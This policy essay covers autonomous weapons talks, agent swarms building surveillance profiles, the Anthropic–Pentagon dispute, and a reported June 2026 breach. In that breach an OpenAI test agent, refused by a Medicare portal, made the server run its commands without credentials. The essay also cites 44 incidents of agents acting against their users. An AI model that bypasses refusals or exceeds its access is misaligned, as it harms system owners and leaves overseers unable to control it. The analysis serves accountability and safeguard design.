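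The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report requires "control and human judgement" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. The Italian delegate said people can exercise this control directly or indirectly. Shortly before the experts made their last changes, Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that the draft listed several parts of this control, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a person can assess whether an attack is legal.

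Türkiye accepted the text on the recorded understanding that a person need not directly control a weapon at every stage, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has already authorised. On this permissive reading, passing the lorry from drone 3 to drone 7 would be acceptable if the officer's limits allowed it, so it matters a great deal whether those limits cover the size of the explosive or the people nearby. France listed another gap relevant to this case, which is that the experts had not settled how far a system may change the limits of its own mission.

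Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the text dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development, and to ethics. Human Rights Watch blamed states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

Part of the idea remains. According to the chair, the measures for reducing risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A force could hardly meet this requirement for a swarm by studying a single drone. But the French delegate also listed the technical details of testing among the missing elements, so two governments could run very different tests and both claim to understand their swarms.

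The chair's summary of the report mentioned no measures specific to groups of systems. In the definition, "specific group of targets" refers to what a force attacks, not the machines it uses. The words "one or more weapons" in the December 2025 draft would cover a swarm, but the experts were still discussing that paragraph on their last day. Anyone relying on that wording would need to check the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

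The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A supplier could not take a swarm outside the definition by calling it a reconnaissance system if the drones can also select and attack targets without human intervention.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

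The members agreed instead that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference chose "develop" for the mandate after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible.

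Counts of how many states support negotiations differ. Human Rights Watch reported in September that 76 states wanted negotiations on binding rules, including 70 members of the Convention, a majority of its members. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites 163 states, which supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly in October. But according to A News, the ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", and a state can support that without wanting a binding treaty.

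The ICRC regretted that the conference had not begun negotiations, and wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. In a working paper published in August, ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a civilian van becomes a military target only because of how soldiers use it. Under this rule, a swarm could attack tanks, but only a weapon aimed by a person could attack the van. The ICRC argues that civilians are harder to protect because people have difficulty predicting and limiting what autonomous weapons do. This argument is especially strong for swarms, because their behaviour also depends on how the drones interact.

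Austria's delegate warned that without new rules, each country would interpret the existing law in its own way, which could undermine that law.

The United States holds that existing law applies to any weapon. In September its delegate asked for more work on how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and for governments to share information about their own practice. In an earlier round of talks, described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected to the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control", arguing that existing law contains no such requirement and that states understand such terms differently.

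Russia also considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It objected to the same term, calling it subjective, and wants each state to decide how people control its weapons. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war, but offered no evidence.

The case of the fuel lorry supports part of the American argument, because the existing duty to take precautions already counts against drone 7's attack. But that duty does not specify what the software must check before it passes a target to another drone. A treaty or agreed guidance could specify these checks, though skipping them would breach international law only under a treaty, and only for states that had joined it.

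Campaigners were much more critical than the UN. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, called the result a "watered-down mandate" and said that delay endangers civilians. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had accused some states of using the consensus rule to prevent progress. The campaigners are right that the mandate guarantees no new rules, but it does commit the members to working on a text. The experts' earlier mandate committed them only to working on a list of elements.

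States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the Convention, where no state would have a veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined their treaty. Russia calls other forums counterproductive, and South Africa, which supports negotiations, fears that parallel talks would deepen divisions. A treaty without the main military powers could still influence them, but it would not bind the countries with the most advanced swarms.

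### American, British and Chinese policy

The 25 January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Unless a weapon belongs to an exempt category, senior officials must approve it before development and again before forces can use it.

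A 2024 US submission to the UN gives the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), a legal working paper on how weapons select targets, notes that the Pentagon's directive defines an operator as a person, so an orchestrator or another drone cannot be the operator. If drone 3 directs drone 7 to the lorry an operator approved, an operator has still chosen the target. If drone 7 finds and selects a different lorry, no operator has chosen the target, even if another drone's software confirmed the choice.

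Sari cites the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Neither work can show whether the Pentagon changed the directive later that year, so a supplier that claims to comply with the directive should state which edition.

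Other parts of American policy have moved towards more autonomy. In April 2026, without an announcement, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the guidance describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and a possible need for completely autonomous ones. It also notes serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the department's current AI rather than future systems.

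The Pentagon has also been changing who manages these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In early October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These changes affect who buys and commands armed swarms, but do not in themselves change what a swarm may attack.

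Britain and China gave little detail at the September meeting. The British delegate wanted further work under the Convention that draws on legal, military and technical expertise and can win broad support. The Chinese delegate supported developing rules for new technologies under the Convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to all members. The British, Chinese and American delegates did not mention swarms. This is weak evidence about national policy, because a government may have detailed rules that it does not discuss in Geneva. Britain is interested in the weapons themselves, since its Defence Investment Plan includes lethal drone swarms, according to a RUSI commentary.

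Anyone commissioning an armed swarm should ask the ministry for written answers to three questions. Does the whole group count as one weapon system? Which changes to it require a new legal review? When does a person's approval of a target expire?

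## Rules for collecting information on people and answering for agents' actions

Agents without weapons can still harm people through the information they collect. While looking for survivors, the flood service's reading agents may learn that a named man at the school needs insulin and that his house is empty. The rescue crew needs to know about the insulin, but a burglar could use the information about the house.

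### Four conditions on collection

Democracies usually put four conditions on intelligence collection. A law must authorise it. It must be necessary, meaning the agency could not reasonably get what it needs in a less intrusive way. It must be proportionate, so that the intrusion does not outweigh the benefit. The agency may keep the information only as long as it needs it, and share it only with people who have a good reason to see it. Under these conditions, the flood service could record the man's need for insulin and tell the crew, but it should delete the record after the flood and not pass it to an insurer.

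These conditions work best when someone who knows the purpose considers the request as a whole. If an orchestrator tells an agent only to find out who owns a certain house, the agent cannot judge whether the search is necessary, because the instruction does not include the purpose. It cannot judge proportionality either, since most of the intrusion comes from combining its answer with others.

Deleting records also conflicts with checking claims carefully. The agents save a copy of each post so that the officer can verify a claim, and every agent that handles the claim may leave another copy in its log. To delete the man's record, the service has to find every copy. It can make this easier by keeping the posts in one store and giving the agents links, though the agents' summaries may still mention him.

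Agents also weaken a practical limit on surveillance, its cost. Following someone used to take a team of officers, so agencies had to choose their targets carefully. *Social-HUMINT* reports that its agents profiled people at negligible cost.

### How permitted lookups become a profile

Suppose an American agency has bought location records from a data broker. The records identify each phone by a random number instead of a name. An analyst asks about one phone that was near a protest, and an orchestrator gives six agents one question each:

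| Agent | Lookup | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the phone spends the night, from the bought records | A home address |
| 2 | Who owns the house, from the public property register | A name |
| 3 | The owner's page on a professional network | An employer |
| 4 | Where the phone goes on Tuesdays, from the bought records | A cancer clinic |
| 5 | Where it goes on Sundays, from the same records | A church |
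| 6 | The owner's public posts | Friends and political views |

A swarm of agents can build a profile of someone whom nobody suspects of a crime. Each agent learns one thing from a source open to the agency, and together they reveal the person's illness, religion, friends and months of movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The agents' profile reveals more than those records would, but no judge has reviewed it, because the agency bought the data. The court did not decide whether its reasoning also covers bought records.

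Leaving out names gives little protection. If each fact is true of one person in twenty and the facts are unrelated, about six people in a city of a million will match any four facts, and a fifth will usually leave only the person they describe.

Agents can also infer things that people never disclosed. *Social-HUMINT* cites a study by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred sensitive characteristics from real Reddit profiles, and another by Alizadeh and colleagues in which models guessed the demographic characteristics of X users from very little information, with systematic bias. A profile can therefore be both intrusive and wrong, and the person has no chance to correct it. The *Social-HUMINT* agents also predicted, significantly better than chance, which personalised approaches each participant would prefer. Both a fraudster and an officer trying to recruit a source could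 use such predictions.

A limit on how often agents may look someone up should apply to the whole group. If it applied only to each agent, twenty agents allowed ten lookups each could look up the same person 200 times. To enforce a group limit, software could, for example, stop the agents and ask for approval when they try to attach a name to location records, or when together they have collected seven days of someone's movements. The software would have to keep a record of whom the agents have looked up, which is also sensitive and needs its own deletion date.

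### American, British and EU rules

Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on American intelligence, lets agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. The procedures may cover publicly available information, and agencies must use the least intrusive techniques feasible inside the country. In 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework that calls for extra safeguards on sensitive data that agencies buy, but it does not require a warrant. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that under these rules the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei runs Anthropic and was arguing the company's case, but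 the six agents show how this could work.

In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence service needs a warrant to keep or examine a bulk personal dataset, however it obtained the data. A bulk personal dataset is one in which most of the people are of no interest to the service. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner has to approve it. A 2024 amendment added a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Records of clinic visits would probably not qualify.

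British police need authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 for planned covert surveillance that is likely to reveal private information about someone. The Home Office's code of practice tells authorities to consider whether they need authorisation when they systematically collect a person's public posts. Of these rules, this comes closest to solving the profile problem, because it covers the pattern of collection as well as each lookup. However, a senior police officer can give the authorisation without a judge reviewing it.

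The European Union leaves national security to its member states. Its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not cover national security activities. If a spy agency used the six agents only for national security, neither law would apply, but it would still be subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain. If it lent the agents to the police for burglary cases, the AI Act's exclusion would no longer apply. A separate EU directive allows police to process data about health, religion or political opinions only when strictly necessary. The broker selling the location records would need a legal basis for the sale under the GDPR.

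The flood service is a civil body, so it could not use the security exclusions. In the EU, it could record the man's need for insulin under the GDPR's provision for protecting someone's life. It could not simply reuse the posts later to find people who had built extensions without permission.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

A supplier can also use a contract to forbid something the law allows. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, went to court after disagreeing over two such limits.

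*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

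On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. The designation lets the Defense Department keep a company's products out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with bought data. It also considered Claude too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. Amodei says the company offered to work with the department to improve Claude's reliability. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

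The department argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) adds that the military cannot plan with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. These arguments are serious because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation.

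The government had made two designations under different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, and that it had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after installation by the department.

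On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. The judges held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's good intentions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court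 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request and believed the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases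 since 2018.

Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael complaining on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the California court's account, so the two sides still seem to describe the dispute differently.

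Neither side's wording would have solved the profile problem. "All lawful uses" would allow the six lookups wherever they are legal. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only contractual, and the California court found that the company had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Training can make a model refuse some requests, but an agent asked only who owns a house has little reason to refuse. Enforcing such a limit requires a way to inspect what the whole group of agents does.

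### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government gave parliament on 23 November. Dates are in Australian time, so some reports put the breach on 18 June.

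| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the fault and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
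| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI had given the agent a question about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way to make the server run its commands without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

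OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). It then emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency at first rated the incident low-impact, and its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

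At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

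The government's early reassurance was incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles considered visits to three other government websites "entirely normal". According to the November account, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public.

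### Who answers for the breach

Nobody can fine or imprison an agent, so people and organisations have to be responsible for what it does. In the Medicare case, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for responsibility because it built the model, set the task and ran the test. Kwon accepted blame for the late notice, but that does not settle legal liability.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, it is an offence to intentionally access restricted data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI has said its models took actions the company did not intend. If no employee knew what the agent was doing, prosecutors may find it hard to prove the offence, even though a person who did the same thing deliberately could be guilty. A duty to supervise agents, or to report what they do, would avoid part of this difficulty because it need not depend on intent. A government taskforce is examining whether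 anyone broke the law and whether the law is adequate.

Services Australia must answer for its part in the breach. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the agency's portal was an old system with a serious fault, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why government systems had missed the breach. But the fault does not excuse the break-in, which the agent carried out after the portal had refused its requests.

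Responsibility is harder to assign when one company makes the model, another writes the orchestrator and a third party uses the swarm. The flood service should answer to the public for what its agents collect, because it chooses their task and permissions. It should also name a person who can change or withdraw each permission. If the supplier secretly changed the model or ignored a known fault, the service can try to recover its losses under the contract.

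### What five safeguards would have changed

Agent identities are signed labels that show a website whose agent is making a request. No general law requires them, but a company can label its agents voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not cover web servers. If the agent had carried a label, the Medicare portal could have been set to turn it away, and Services Australia could have traced the activity to OpenAI, though the label would not have helped the agency notice the breach. Equipment outside the agent's control would also have to attach the label, since an agent that works around a refusal might remove it.

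The log for a group of agents has to show how their separate actions fit into one plan. Each task should carry the number of the analyst's original question, and the log should record who or what assigned the task, whom it concerned and where the answer went. One agent's search of the property register may look routine, but the joint log would show that it was a step in building a person's profile. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically once those rules apply, but it does not specify how to link several agents' work. Detailed logs of a group's plan are voluntary beyond what such rules require.

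OpenAI already had records of the Medicare breach, and found the breach by reviewing billions of runs. The wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. More detailed logs would have changed little unless software had checked them at the time. An alarm that went off when an agent ran instructions on someone else's server might have cut the time to discovery from 54 days to hours.

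Some laws already require incident reports, but mostly for more serious harm. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A California law passed in 2025 sets a 15-day limit for reporting incidents it defines as critical, which mainly involve injury, death or a risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have met either definition. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

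If Australia had required a report within 72 hours, the GDPR's limit for telling regulators about breaches of personal data, a deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI reported. The rule would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, or shortened the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. Such a rule should therefore name an office that reads reports immediately and passes them on.

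A legal deadline does not guarantee prompt action either. Services Australia had 30 days by law to assess possible breaches of personal data. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches within the required time, according to an official audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

Independent investigation of AI incidents is largely voluntary. Two researchers from METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR wants companies to log all incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several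 companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner. Doing so in the Medicare case might have corrected the account of the other websites before October. It could also have established whether the agent's training had rewarded it for getting around refusals, which the emails between officials cannot show. It could still help OpenAI prevent another breach.

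Outside audits are common in government. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner must by law audit and inspect how the intelligence services use their powers, and Australia's national auditor examined Services Australia. Outside audits of AI companies are mostly voluntary. Such an audit would have had the best chance of preventing the Medicare breach, if it had taken place before June and covered internal tests. The auditors could have asked why an agent without the usual safeguards had access to live government websites. An audit of the portal might also have helped, since Services Australia's own testers helped confirm the fault within five days of OpenAI's email.
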